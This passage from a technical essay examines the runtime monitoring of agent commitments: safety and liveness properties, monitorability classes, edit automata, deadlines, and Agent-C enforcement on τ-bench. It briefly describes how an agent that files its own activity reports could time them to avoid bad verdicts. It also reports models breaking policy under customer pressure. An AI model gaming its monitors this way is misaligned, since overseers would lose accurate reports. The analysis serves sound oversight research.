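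The opposite rule, never to start a program that eventually stops, satisfies the condition. A monitor can run a copy of each program and raise an alarm if the copy stops. But the alarm may come years after the breach, so the monitor can detect the breach but not prevent it. To block a forbidden step, a monitor has to decide in finite time whether the step is forbidden. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, include this requirement in their version of Schneider's theorem.

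*On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers but only as many programs as whole numbers, so most safety properties have no program that can monitor them. This matters little in practice, since operators choose rules they can write down, and a rule like NEVER takes very little computation to check.

### Monitors that hold actions back

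Schneider's theorem assumes that the monitor can only stop the agent. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. They call a monitor with both powers an *edit automaton*. In their later paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory to programs that may run forever and proved that edit automata can enforce some commitments that are not safety properties. By their definition, a monitor enforces a commitment only if the actions it lets through always keep the commitment, and it lets all the agent's actions through unchanged when they already keep it.

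Suppose the office agent records transfers in the company's books, each as a debit to one account followed by a matching credit to another. The agent may write notes between the two entries, but it must complete every transfer it starts, and must do so before starting another. This commitment is not a safety property, because an agent that enters a debit and then writes notes forever breaks it without producing a bad prefix. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing can repair two debits in a row. If a monitor that can only stop the agent allows a debit, the credit may never follow. If it stops the agent at the debit, it may block a transfer that the agent would have completed.

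An edit automaton can hold the entries in a buffer:

1. The agent debits 100 from one account. The monitor holds the entry back and returns the usual success message.
2. The agent writes a note. The monitor holds that back too.
3. The agent credits 100 to the other account. The transfer is now complete, and the monitor releases all three entries to the real books in their original order.
4. The agent debits 50 and then writes notes forever. The monitor never releases these entries.

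The real books contain the complete transfer and the note from step 2, but nothing from step 4. The monitor has enforced the commitment on the books, but it has not determined whether the agent keeps it, because the agent might still enter the missing credit after any number of notes.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for *renewal properties*. Their definition applies a commitment to finite sequences as well as infinite ones. In the example, a finite sequence keeps the commitment if it contains no unfinished transfer and no forbidden overlap. A commitment is a renewal property if an infinite trace keeps it exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A monitor that empties its buffer whenever the sequence so far keeps the commitment will eventually release everything a compliant agent does. The theorem also requires that the empty sequence keeps the commitment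 and that a program can check whether any given finite sequence does. Every safety property is a renewal property, so edit automata can enforce strictly more commitments than monitors that only stop the agent.

These monitors still can't enforce EACH if every request needs its own answer. Suppose each new request arrives before the agent has answered the previous one. The agent answers every request, but one is always open after the first arrives, so the only finite beginning of the record that keeps the commitment is the empty one. Ligatti and colleagues give this counterexample in terms of a program that opens and closes resources. The monitors can't enforce ONCE because the empty sequence contains no report. They could enforce the weaker commitment that any agent that acts must eventually deliver the report, by holding back all other actions until it does.

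A monitor can rarely do this with an office agent. It can't fake sending an email if the agent needs the reply, and it can't insert a signature without the key. Buffering works for the books because the company controls them and nobody outside has to respond before the transfer is complete.

### What prohibitions leave out

A finite record can prove that an agent violated a safety property, but not that it never will. For example, a record of ten thousand approved payments gives at most statistical support for a commitment never to make a payment without approval.

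Proof of a breach may also come too late. Bauer and colleagues remark that once a program has accessed a forbidden resource, there is no way to "un-access" it. Likewise, a log can refute NEVER only after the agent has made an unapproved payment, and the company may not get the money back. Kannan and colleagues add that human operators may not respond to an alarm fast enough, or may not know what to do. Where the harm is irreversible, the monitor has to act before the step, and the rule has to name a step that the monitor can block. For example, if nobody can cancel a bank transfer once the agent has scheduled it, the rule must require approval for the scheduling.

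A more basic objection is that an agent that does nothing keeps NEVER and every other rule that only forbids actions. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. The automaton for this rule lets the seller stop work altogether and keep the money. Careful drafting doesn't remove the problem. Bauer and colleagues assume that not running a program is always acceptable, and Ligatti and colleagues prove that their monitors need this assumption. So if a monitor can enforce a commitment by stopping the agent, the agent can keep that commitment by doing nothing.

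The objection doesn't apply to safety properties with deadlines, since an idle agent breaks EACH-24 a day after the first request. But a simple monitor, which can only stop the agent, can't enforce these properties because they require the agent to work.

A defender of the view can reply that usefulness is a separate matter. An operator who gets no work from an agent will replace it without needing to prove a breach. This seems right for the office agent but is less convincing for Dargasz's delivery agent, because the person in the water depends on the rescue and has no say in whether anyone replaces the agent.

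### Prohibitions for language-model agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of enforcement to language-model agents. Its system, Agent-C, checks each tool call before the agent makes it. Agent-C translates the rules and the log into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether the log, with the new call added, could still be extended into a finished session that satisfies the rules. If not, the call would turn the log into a bad prefix, so Agent-C rejects it and has the model generate another.

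Rules in Agent-C use five predicates. Two of them express prohibitions: "Forall" restricts the arguments of every call to a tool, and "Before" requires an earlier call. NEVER becomes

`Before(pay(invoice = i), True, approve(invoice = j), i == j)`

where "True" means that the rule applies to all payments. Unlike the automaton above, this rule allows the agent to pay an approved invoice twice. An operator could prevent that by adding a condition on the stored payment data, which Agent-C can query.

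The other three predicates require the agent to make calls. "After" requires a later call, as EACH does, "Exists" requires a call at some point, as ONCE does, and "Seq" requires two calls in a given order. A missing call is normally no reason to block anything, because the agent can still make it later. Agent-C therefore assumes that every session ends, and checks for missing calls when the agent tries to finish. It prevents breaches of prohibitions, but it can only flag a missing call, which it does by ending the session with an error marker. The paper's proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without this marker.

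Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a company's written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Conformance* is the percentage of tasks in which the agent follows the policy, and *utility* is the percentage in which it also completes the task. The table compares unrestricted agents with the same agents under Agent-C.

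| Model and tasks | Conformance, unrestricted | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, unrestricted | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

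In another 17 retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy and completed the harmful task in 29.4% of cases when unrestricted and in none with Agent-C.

Agent-C's design guarantees full conformance with prohibitions, provided that the formal rules match the written policy. But an idle agent would also score 100 for conformance with rules that only forbid, and its utility would be zero. An agent can follow every prohibition and still fail many tasks. Under Agent-C, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows the airline policy every time but completes fewer than half of the tasks. Some of the gain in utility may come from how the paper defines utility, which excludes tasks that the agent completes by breaking the policy.

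*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports much worse results from blocking in another study on τ-bench. Enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished fewer than 5% of their tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The survey notes that this finding comes from a single study. Agent-C may do better partly because it has the model replace a rejected call with one that satisfies the rules.

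The survey, which covers 38 studies, uses "safety property" for any temporal-logic formula about a finite plan, and it treats the plan as complete. By that definition ONCE is a safety property too, since it is false of any plan that ends without a report. The survey's use of the term for the requirements on agents therefore doesn't show that researchers have already adopted the view. Nor does it show how many of these specifications are safety properties in the strict sense, though one of the survey's own examples, that authentication must come before data access, has the same form as NEVER. The survey's main measure of success is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while satisfying the property. Even when every rule is a prohibition, the agent must also complete the task to succeed on this measure. That is a requirement like ONCE, and evaluators can check it because a test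 run ends.

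## The view that a verdict need only remain possible

An operator who accepts only safety properties must reject ONCE, although a monitor can confirm it as soon as the report arrives. The operator must also reject NEVER and ONCE combined into one commitment. An unapproved payment would refute the combination, but an agent that idles forever violates it without leaving a bad prefix. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues use a requirement of the same form in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* to show how much researchers disagree about the word "monitorable". Schneider's definition excludes this requirement, as does Viswanathan and Kim's, but the definition that most authors credit to Pnueli and Zaks includes it.

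That broader definition doesn't require the monitor to catch every breach. It asks whether the monitor could still reach a verdict of either kind.

### Weak, BLS and strong monitorability

Amjad and colleagues compare three definitions, which differ in how often a verdict has to be available.

- A commitment is *weakly* monitorable if at least one log refutes or confirms it.
- A commitment is *BLS* monitorable if every log can be extended to a log that refutes or confirms it.
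- A commitment is *strongly* monitorable if every trace has a finite beginning that refutes or confirms it.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (BLS) call a log "ugly" if no extension of it is a good or a bad prefix. A commitment is BLS monitorable when it has no ugly logs.

In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks defined a commitment as monitorable after a given log if some finite continuation of that log would settle it. To define monitorability for the commitment itself, one can require this after some log, which gives weak monitorability, or after every log, which gives BLS monitorability. Most later authors chose "every". Aceto and colleagues point out that Pnueli and Zaks probably meant "some", since they call a property non-monitorable only if it is not monitorable after any log. The names also vary. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), which deals with clock times, uses "strongly monitorable" to mean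 roughly what BLS monitorable means here.

A monitor never reaches a verdict on some traces, however long it runs. In topology, the set of these traces is called the *frontier* of the commitment. The frontier of NEVER contains every trace that keeps the commitment, the frontier of ONCE contains every trace without a report, and the frontier of EACH contains every trace. A commitment is weakly monitorable if its frontier is not the set of all traces, BLS monitorable if every log can be extended to a trace outside the frontier, and strongly monitorable if the frontier is empty. So NEVER is BLS monitorable even though a monitor watching an agent that always complies will never reach a verdict.

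### The hierarchy

Amjad and colleagues prove that the three definitions form a hierarchy together with the safety and guarantee properties. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it, and its examples belong to none of those classes.

| Class | Examples that no narrower class contains |
|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | Deliver the report within 24 hours |
| Safety or guarantee | NEVER, EACH-24, ONCE |
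| Obligation | NEVER and ONCE together |
| BLS monitorable | EACH, unless the user releases the agent |
| Weakly monitorable | EACH, unless the manager waives it on the first day |
| All commitments | EACH |

A commitment is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property. Manna and Pnueli use "obligation", in a sense unrelated to duties, for any property built from finitely many safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or".

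Every safety property is BLS monitorable because any given log either has a continuation that breaks the commitment or has none. If it has one, that continuation has a bad prefix, so a verdict is still possible. If it has none, the log already confirms the commitment. The argument for guarantee properties is the same with the two verdicts exchanged.

If commitments A and B are each BLS monitorable, so is "A and B". Any log can be extended until it settles A. If it refutes A, it refutes the pair, and otherwise it can be extended further until it settles B. The same holds for any finite list of commitments, but not for every infinite one. "Deliver at least one report", "deliver at least two reports" and so on are each BLS monitorable, but together they require infinitely many reports, which no finite log can confirm or refute.

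Two commitments can each be weakly monitorable even though their combination is not. Suppose one is "EACH, unless the first day is a public holiday" and the other is "EACH, unless the first day is a working day". Each is weakly monitorable because the first day could confirm it. But the first day will confirm only one of them, and the other will then require EACH. An agent therefore keeps both only if it keeps EACH, which no log can settle.

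The last two steps in the table differ only in how long the exception is available. If the manager can waive EACH only on the first day, every log is ugly once that day has passed without a waiver. If the user can release the agent at any time, no log is ugly.

### Always, sometimes or never

*On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2022) classifies commitments by the verdicts a monitor can reach. A commitment is *always finitely refutable* if every breach can be detected from a finite log, *never finitely refutable* if no breach can, and *sometimes finitely refutable* if only some can. It is likewise always, never or sometimes *finitely satisfiable*, depending on which fulfilments can be detected from a finite log. The four "always" and "never" classes are the safety, guarantee, liveness and morbidity properties, and the paper introduces the two "sometimes" classes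 to cover the remaining cases.

Leaving aside commitments that every trace keeps or every trace breaks, each commitment belongs to one class of each kind. All nine possible combinations occur.

| | Every fulfilment shows | Some fulfilments show | No fulfilment shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every breach shows** | Deliver the report within 24 hours | Make no payment without approval for as long as the contract lasts | NEVER |
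| **Some breaches show** | Get approval eventually, and pay nothing before then | Accept the job within an hour, then answer every request eventually unless the user releases you | NEVER and ONCE together |
| **No breach shows** | ONCE | EACH, unless the user releases the agent | EACH |

The contract in the top row has no fixed end. If it ends without an unapproved payment, the log shows that the agent kept the commitment, but if it runs forever, no finite log can show this.

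The commitment in the center is neither safety, guarantee, liveness nor morbidity. Havelund and Peled call this class "quaestio", Latin for "question". An hour without an acceptance refutes the commitment, and an acceptance in time followed by a release confirms it. If the agent accepts in time and the user never releases it, no log will ever settle the matter. (Some authors use "sometimes" more loosely. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) it means "in at least one case", which makes NEVER sometimes refutable as well as always refutable.)

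The classes describe which verdicts are possible at the start, not whether they stay possible. For example, "NEVER and ONCE together" and "accept the job within an hour, and answer every request eventually" are both sometimes refutable and never satisfiable. But an unapproved payment can refute the first at any time, whereas the second becomes plain EACH once the agent has accepted the job, and every log from then on is ugly. Havelund and Peled find both BLS monitorable and unmonitorable commitments in three of the nine combinations, namely the center and the cells to its right and below it.

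### A release clause makes any commitment BLS monitorable

Amjad and colleagues separate the BLS monitorable commitments from the obligation properties with a construction that works for any commitment X. They take an event c that X doesn't mention and define X′ as the commitment "X, or c happens at some point". Adding a single c to any log confirms X′, so X′ has no ugly logs and is BLS monitorable, even if X is not weakly monitorable.

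Let X be EACH and let c be the user's message "I release you". The new commitment is "I will answer every request eventually, unless you release me". It is BLS monitorable because the user can always give up the claim to an answer by sending c, and the log then proves that the agent has kept its word. But no log can prove a breach, even after the user has waited two years for an answer, because the agent might still answer and the user might still release it.

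The clause can even weaken a commitment that was checkable before. Read literally, "I will make no payment without approval, unless you release me at some point" has no bad prefixes, since a release next year would excuse a payment made today. Rewording it as "I will make no payment without approval until you release me" makes it a safety property, because a later release doesn't excuse an earlier payment. Similar rewording doesn't help with EACH, because even if a release covers only future requests, the agent can still answer the old ones later.

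Adding a prohibition can make a commitment BLS monitorable, just as adding a release can. NEVER and EACH together are BLS monitorable because an unapproved payment can follow any log and would refute the pair. But adding NEVER doesn't help the monitor judge unanswered requests. BLS monitorability applies to the commitment as a whole and doesn't show which part a verdict would be about.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) partly remedies this by recording whether a commitment can only be confirmed, can only be refuted, or can be either. EACH with a release clause falls into the same class as ONCE, so the operator knows that no breach will ever show. But NEVER and EACH together fall into the same class as NEVER alone, so the operator can't tell from the class that the EACH part can't be checked.

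When a commitment has a release clause, the verdict also depends on who released the agent. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, study an assistant in a company's group chat that has promised someone to do a task once a condition holds, and then sees a message canceling the request. The cancellation counts only if it comes from the person who received the promise, or from someone authorized by that person or by company policy. Without a written policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after another colleague canceled it directly, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. When nobody had canceled anything, they dropped it in 31% and 17% of runs, respectively. A monitor that accepted any cancellation as a release would confirm the commitment in the runs where the colleague canceled it, although that colleague had no right to release the agent.

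Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake, carrying out the task in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it canceled it. This doesn't breach a commitment with a release clause, because the cancellation in the log already establishes that the commitment was met. To catch this mistake, an operator needs a separate prohibition on acting after a release.

### The case for monitoring anyway

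Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart build a monitor with three verdicts, "true", "false" and "unknown", from two automata. The first accepts logs that still have a compliant continuation, and the second accepts logs that still have a continuation in breach. The verdict is "false" if the first automaton rejects the log, "true" if the second rejects it, and "unknown" if both accept it.

Amjad and colleagues treat "unknown" as a missing verdict, not a third truth value, because the agent's trace either keeps EACH or breaks it, even if no log shows which. So a monitor can't work out the verdict on a compound commitment from the verdicts on its parts. Before any state of a light has been recorded, "the light is on at some point" and "the light is off at some point" are both unknown, but "the light is on at some point or off at some point" is already true.

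"Unknown" covers two different situations, because a verdict may still be possible or the log may be ugly, meaning that no verdict can ever be reached. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, propose monitors that distinguish the two and stop when the log turns ugly. Suppose an agent must begin either by taking on a one-off job, which it must eventually finish, or by taking over the help desk, where it must eventually answer every request. This commitment is only weakly monitorable. If the agent does neither at the start, the monitor reports a breach. If it takes the job, the monitor waits for confirmation. If it takes the help desk, the monitor stops at once, which frees memory and computing time. Both can be scarce on a robot, and Ferrando and Cardoso's example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility.

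A monitor of this kind is a finite-state machine, so checking whether a verdict is still possible means searching for a path from the current state to a "true" or "false" state. Havelund and Peled recommend doing this before monitoring starts. The machine's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so searching after every event could take doubly exponential time each time.

The usual reason for refusing such commitments is that the monitor may end up running uselessly. Ferrando and Cardoso's proposal answers this well, since their monitor stops when it can no longer reach a verdict and may catch a breach before then. For EACH on its own, however, the monitor would stop before the first event.

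Whether occasional verdicts are good enough depends on what the operator needs them for. Aceto and colleagues contrast a monitor that guards a critical component against faulty input, which has to identify every violation, with one that looks for bugs as best it can. An operator who wants to learn about some of the agent's failures needs only the second kind. Someone who relies on a promise needs something closer to the first, and BLS monitorability is of very little use to them.

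### Verdicts that the monitor may take back

A monitor can give a more informative verdict than "unknown" if that verdict can be revised later. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's logic RV-LTL keeps the final verdicts "true" and "false" but splits "unknown" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitor chooses between these two by evaluating the commitment as if the log were a complete run. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) uses four similar states, called current satisfaction, permanent satisfaction, current violation and permanent violation.

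The split between presumably true and presumably false adds nothing for the simplest commitments. NEVER is always presumably true until a breach occurs, and ONCE is always presumably false until the report arrives. The split is informative when NEVER and ONCE are combined, because the provisional verdict changes from presumably false to presumably true when the agent delivers the report.

Amjad and colleagues illustrate a problem with provisional verdicts using a light that alternates between on and off forever. The light satisfies the requirement that it be on infinitely often, but no finite log can settle this, so the monitor gives only provisional verdicts. A log that ends while the light is on yields "presumably true", and one that ends a step later yields "presumably false". The verdict depends entirely on the last entry, and so on when the observer stops.

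The same is true of EACH at a busy help desk. The agent looks compliant if the log ends just after an answer but noncompliant if it ends just after a new request, even if it has answered every earlier request within a minute. Whoever chooses when to audit can therefore choose the result. An agent that files its own activity reports could file each one right after an answer and never receive a bad verdict, as long as it kept answering occasionally.

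### Verdicts that settle in the long run

One could judge the whole sequence of provisional verdicts instead of the latest one. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kevin Kelly studies methods that may change their answer many times but must eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when they have done so.

By this standard, the provisional verdicts on EACH are less arbitrary than they look, because they settle on "presumably false" exactly when the agent breaks the commitment. If the agent breaks EACH, some request never gets an answer, and the verdict stays "presumably false" from that request onward. If the agent keeps EACH, the verdict is "presumably true" again and again, but it may never settle, as with the light.

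No other rule for giving verdicts can do better. Suppose some rule always settled on the right verdict about EACH. The agent receives a request, and nothing else happens until the rule outputs "broken". It must eventually do so, because a trace in which nothing else ever happened would break EACH. The agent then answers, and no new request arrives until the rule outputs "kept", as it eventually must if no more requests come. Another request then arrives, and the cycle repeats forever. The agent answers every request, but the rule keeps changing its verdict, so it never settles on one.

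The same argument applies to any commitment that has an ugly log, because after such a log both compliance and breach always remain possible. Every commitment on which some rule always settles is therefore BLS monitorable. The converse is false, so settling in the long run is the stricter standard. "EACH, unless the user releases the agent" and the combination of NEVER and EACH are both BLS monitorable, but no rule always settles on either. The argument applies to the first when the user never releases the agent, and to the second when the agent never pays without approval. A monitor can always settle on NEVER and ONCE together if it starts with "broken", switches to "kept" when the report arrives, and switches back for good if an unapproved payment occurs. The drawback for an operator is that this standard never sets a day on which the current verdict is safe to act on.

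The philosopher of science John Watkins, in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958), discussed "all-and-some" statements such as "every event has a cause". Failing to find an event's cause doesn't refute the statement, because the cause may still turn up, and finding the causes of a thousand events doesn't prove that the next one has a cause. EACH has the same structure, since it requires that every request get some later answer. Watkins thought such statements could still influence science, for instance by encouraging researchers to keep looking for causes. Broersen gives undated obligations a similar role when he accepts them as specifications for a designer.

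### Runs that may simply end

All of these results assume that runs are infinite. Aceto and colleagues also allow runs that stop, and assume that the monitor gets no signal when a run stops. The only strongly monitorable commitments are then those that every run keeps and those that every run breaks.

The proof, already given in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, starts with an agent that stops before doing anything. If this empty run keeps the commitment, a monitor that reaches a verdict on every run must confirm the commitment on the empty log, because nothing more will be logged. But every run starts with the empty log, and the monitor can't take back its verdict, so it has confirmed the commitment for all runs. If its verdicts are correct, every run keeps the commitment. If the empty run breaks the commitment, the same reasoning shows that every run does.

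Among the running examples, this affects "deliver the report within 24 hours". Suppose the log contains only the agent's own actions, and the agent crashes in the third hour. Nothing more enters the log, so the monitor cannot detect that 24 hours have passed. A separate clock that keeps adding entries after the crash solves the problem. Alpern and Schneider's convention of repeating the last state forever has the same effect in the theory, because it keeps the log growing.

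The weaker definitions are more robust to letting runs end. NEVER and ONCE remain BLS monitorable, and EACH remains unmonitorable. But some commitments no longer belong to any class in the hierarchy. An example is the commitment to send a signal forever, made by a device that can do nothing else. If runs can't end, every trace satisfies this commitment, so the monitor can confirm it before the first signal. If runs can end, the monitor can never confirm it or rule it out from a log, because a silence may be the end of the run or a pause before the next signal.

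The difficulty arises because the monitor does not see the end of the run. If every run is finite and the log records its end, a monitor can wait until then to decide any commitment, including EACH, though this amounts to treating the end of the run as a deadline.

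## The view that every duty needs a deadline

The end of a run is one deadline, but an operator can also write deadlines into the commitments themselves, replacing each "eventually" with "within" a stated time. Broersen, and Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, want deadlines because they doubt that an agent can violate a duty without one. Monitoring requires deadlines even if that doubt is mistaken. An agent that never delivers a report may have broken its duty, but no finite log can prove it, so an operator who wants proof has to add a deadline.

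### What a time limit changes

A 24-hour limit turns EACH into EACH-24, which a log can refute but not confirm. The same limit helps more with ONCE, because a log of the first day then always confirms or refutes it. For a log to do the same for EACH-24, the operator also has to limit how long the commitment lasts. Suppose the agent promises to answer, within 24 hours, every request that arrives in the next seven days. The last request could arrive at the end of the seventh day, so a log of eight days is enough to confirm or refute the promise.

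If one answer discharges all earlier requests, as in the formula for EACH, a monitor for EACH-24 only has to store the arrival time of the oldest open request. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) points out that no fixed amount of memory is enough in general if an answer can also come too early. Suppose each answer must come between two and five hours after the request. An answer at noon discharges a request from 9:00 but not one from 11:00, so the monitor has to store the time of every open request. The memory it needs is limited only if the number of requests that can arrive in an hour is limited.

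### Why the clock has to keep running

*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains why a time limit moves a commitment from liveness towards safety. The explanation depends on an assumption about time that Henzinger's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), works out in detail.

Suppose a request arrives at time 0 and is followed by entries at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 of an hour and so on, none of which is an answer. The trace has infinitely many entries, but they all come before the one-hour mark. It breaks EACH-24, since the request never gets an answer. Yet no finite beginning of it is a bad prefix, because at every entry the agent still has more than 23 hours left. If such traces are allowed, EACH-24 is not a safety property.

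Henzinger therefore defines safety relative to an assumption. A property P is a safety property relative to an assumption A if every trace that satisfies A but breaks P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace satisfying both A and P. If A is the assumption that the clock eventually passes every hour, then EACH-24 is a safety property relative to A. When an agent breaks the commitment, the clock must still pass the 24-hour mark, and the log up to that point shows the violation.

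Assumption A is itself a liveness property, since the clock can still go on to pass every hour, whatever it has shown so far. A deadline therefore keeps the "eventually" in EACH but replaces an assumption about the agent, which may have reasons to procrastinate, with an assumption about time. Amara and colleagues also assume A, on the grounds that no real system can produce a trace whose clock stalls.

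But the log also has to record the passage of time, so it needs entries from a clock that keeps running if the agent crashes. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) includes a clock tick among the events a monitor observes. With hourly ticks, the log shows a breach at most an hour after the deadline.

The ticks also limit how precisely a log can measure a wait. If the log records only the hour of each event, a request at 9:10 on Monday and an answer at 9:50 on Tuesday appear exactly 24 hours apart, although the real wait was 40 minutes longer. A clock whose hours start at half past would record the events as 8:30 and 9:30, which are 25 hours apart. In the thesis, Henzinger calls a property *digitizable* if a trace satisfies it exactly when the readings of every hourly clock, whatever minute its hours start, satisfy it. He proves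 that a digitizable property is a safety property in exact time if and only if it is one in digital time. A single hourly clock never shows a violation of EACH-24 that didn't happen, but it can miss one when the answer is less than an hour late.

### Counting negations

Operators often combine several conditions in one commitment, and it may not be obvious whether the deadlines they added are enough. Amara and colleagues give a simple test for formulas of metric temporal logic (MTL), which extends LTL with time intervals. They call a commitment monitorable if some monitor detects every breach or some monitor detects every fulfilment. This definition is stricter than BLS monitorability, which only requires that a verdict remain possible.

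The test applies to a formula written with "not", "and" and "until" alone. F φ becomes "true U φ", G φ becomes "not (true U not φ)", and "if a, then b" becomes "not (a and not b)". After canceling double negations, EACH reads

`not (true U (request and not (true U answer)))`

We then ignore every "until" that has a time limit or is used only to say "at the next step", and count the negations that apply to each of the others.

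- If all the counts are even, a monitor can detect every fulfilment.
- If all the counts are odd, a monitor can detect every breach.
- If no "until" remains, a monitor can detect both.

This is because an "until" under an even number of negations requires something to happen, and the log shows when it does. Under an odd number, it requires that something not happen, and the log shows if it happens anyway. If a formula mixes the two, the monitor may wait forever without being able to tell whether the formula was satisfied or violated. The table applies the test to the running examples.

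| Commitment | Formula | Negations above each unlimited "until" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | true U report | 0 | Every fulfilment shows |
| NEVER | not (true U (pay and not approved)) | 1 | Every breach shows |
| EACH | not (true U (request and not (true U answer))) | 1 and 2 | No guarantee |
| EACH-24 | not (true U (request and not (true U≤24 answer))) | 1 | Every breach shows |
| Report within 24 hours | true U≤24 report | None left | Both show |

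The deadline in EACH-24 works by removing the "until" that had an even count. How deeply the formula nests its operators makes no difference.

A commitment can have a mixture of even and odd counts and still be monitorable. "EACH or not EACH" has such a mixture, but every trace satisfies it, so a monitor can confirm it at once. Showing that EACH itself is unmonitorable therefore requires a separate argument, such as the one that any log can be continued to either satisfy or violate EACH.

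The test also detects misplaced deadlines. Suppose the agent must acknowledge every complaint within five hours and, after the acknowledgement, eventually resolve it. The formula sets a deadline for the acknowledgement but none on the "until" for the resolution. That "until" has an even count, while "always" has an odd one. An agent that acknowledges a complaint in time but never resolves it breaks the commitment without leaving a bad prefix. Amara and colleagues prove that a formula with the same structure is not monitorable in their sense.

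They derive the test from results about their own, more expressive timed logic. They identify the largest class of formulas in that logic that their monitors can handle, and translate each one into a monitor automatically. They have to rely on a formula's form because no algorithm can decide, for every MTL formula, whether some trace satisfies it.

Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every timed automaton (a finite automaton with clocks), whether the property it describes is monitorable. The proof relies on the known result that no algorithm can decide whether a given timed automaton accepts every finite sequence of timed events. From any such automaton, one can build a property that involves a special marker. If the automaton accepts the events before the first marker, the property is confirmed when that marker appears. If the automaton rejects them, the property holds only if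 the marker then appears infinitely often, which no log can settle. So the property has an ugly log exactly when the automaton rejects some sequence, and an algorithm that could decide monitorability could also decide whether the automaton accepts every sequence.

Deadlines can also help an operator check, before deploying an agent, whether a long list of rules is consistent. Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that an algorithm can do this for a fragment of MTL that includes commitments of the same kind as NEVER and EACH-24.

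### A limit that nobody states

An agent might promise to answer every request within some fixed number of hours without saying what the number is. This promise is stronger than EACH. If the agent answers the first request after one hour, the second after two, the third after three, and so on, it keeps EACH but breaks this promise, because the waits eventually exceed any fixed number of hours.

Computer scientists have studied such unstated bounds. Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger proposed *finitary fairness*, which requires every run to have some unknown bound on how many times in a row a scheduler passes over a process that is ready to act. Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi added a "prompt" version of "eventually" to LTL. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if a single bound, which the formula doesn't name, works for all the system's runs.

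An operator cannot use a log to check a promise that every request will be answered within some unstated time limit. Suppose the longest wait in the log so far is m hours, counting requests that are still open. If the agent answers all open requests within the next hour, and every later request within an hour of receiving it, no request ever waits more than m + 1 hours and the promise is kept. The log therefore cannot refute the promise. It cannot confirm the promise either, because waits could grow without limit from the next request on.

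For each number k, "every request is answered within k hours" is a safety property. The promise to answer every request within some unstated bound is the union of these properties over all k, and a union of infinitely many safety properties need not be a safety property. A designer can still use an unstated bound. Alur and Henzinger show that a program proved correct under finitary fairness works with every fair finite-state scheduler, so the designer doesn't have to specify any particular timing in the proof.

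A promise to respond within a stated time can be refuted, even if that time is ten years, although proving a breach may then take ten years. The agent could also state the time later, as long as it has a deadline for doing so. If it must state its response time by the end of the first week, failing to do so is a breach, and once it states a time, the log can be checked against it. If it may state the time "eventually", no finite record can show that an agent that never states one has broken its promise.

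### The longest wait so far

A log can show that a particular bound on response time is false, but it can't show that no bound exists. Boker and colleagues study measures that assign a number to a trace, including the longest response time. If a log contains a wait of 30 hours, the longest response time of the complete trace is at least 30 hours, however long the log grows. If the claim "no request ever waits more than v hours" is false, some finite log will show that it is.

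Suppose the agent has answered one request after two hours and another after five, and a third has been open for seven. The longest wait so far is seven hours, because the third request's final wait can't be shorter than that. The shortest is two hours, because Henzinger and colleagues count a request towards the shortest response time only once it is answered. Later answers can lower the shortest time but not raise it, so the log is enough to refute "every request waits at least three hours".

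The long-run average, by contrast, can still take any value from zero to infinity after any log, as Boker and colleagues observe. Suppose the agent has answered a thousand requests in an hour each, so the average over the log is one hour. If every later request takes 100 hours, the average approaches 100 hours, because the first thousand requests eventually make almost no difference. The average can be infinite even if the agent answers every request, since the waits may keep growing.

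An operator who doesn't know which deadline to impose could publish the longest wait so far and let each user compare it with the delay they can tolerate. That figure would be exact for past requests, but it wouldn't guarantee that the next request will be answered as quickly. A commitment to answer 95% of requests within 24 hours would need a statistical check.

### When the end of the run is the deadline

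Many tools for language-model agents avoid clock times by using LTL on finite traces (LTLf). This logic treats each trace as a completed run, and a finite automaton can check any of its formulas, so even EACH can be judged true or false when the trace ends.

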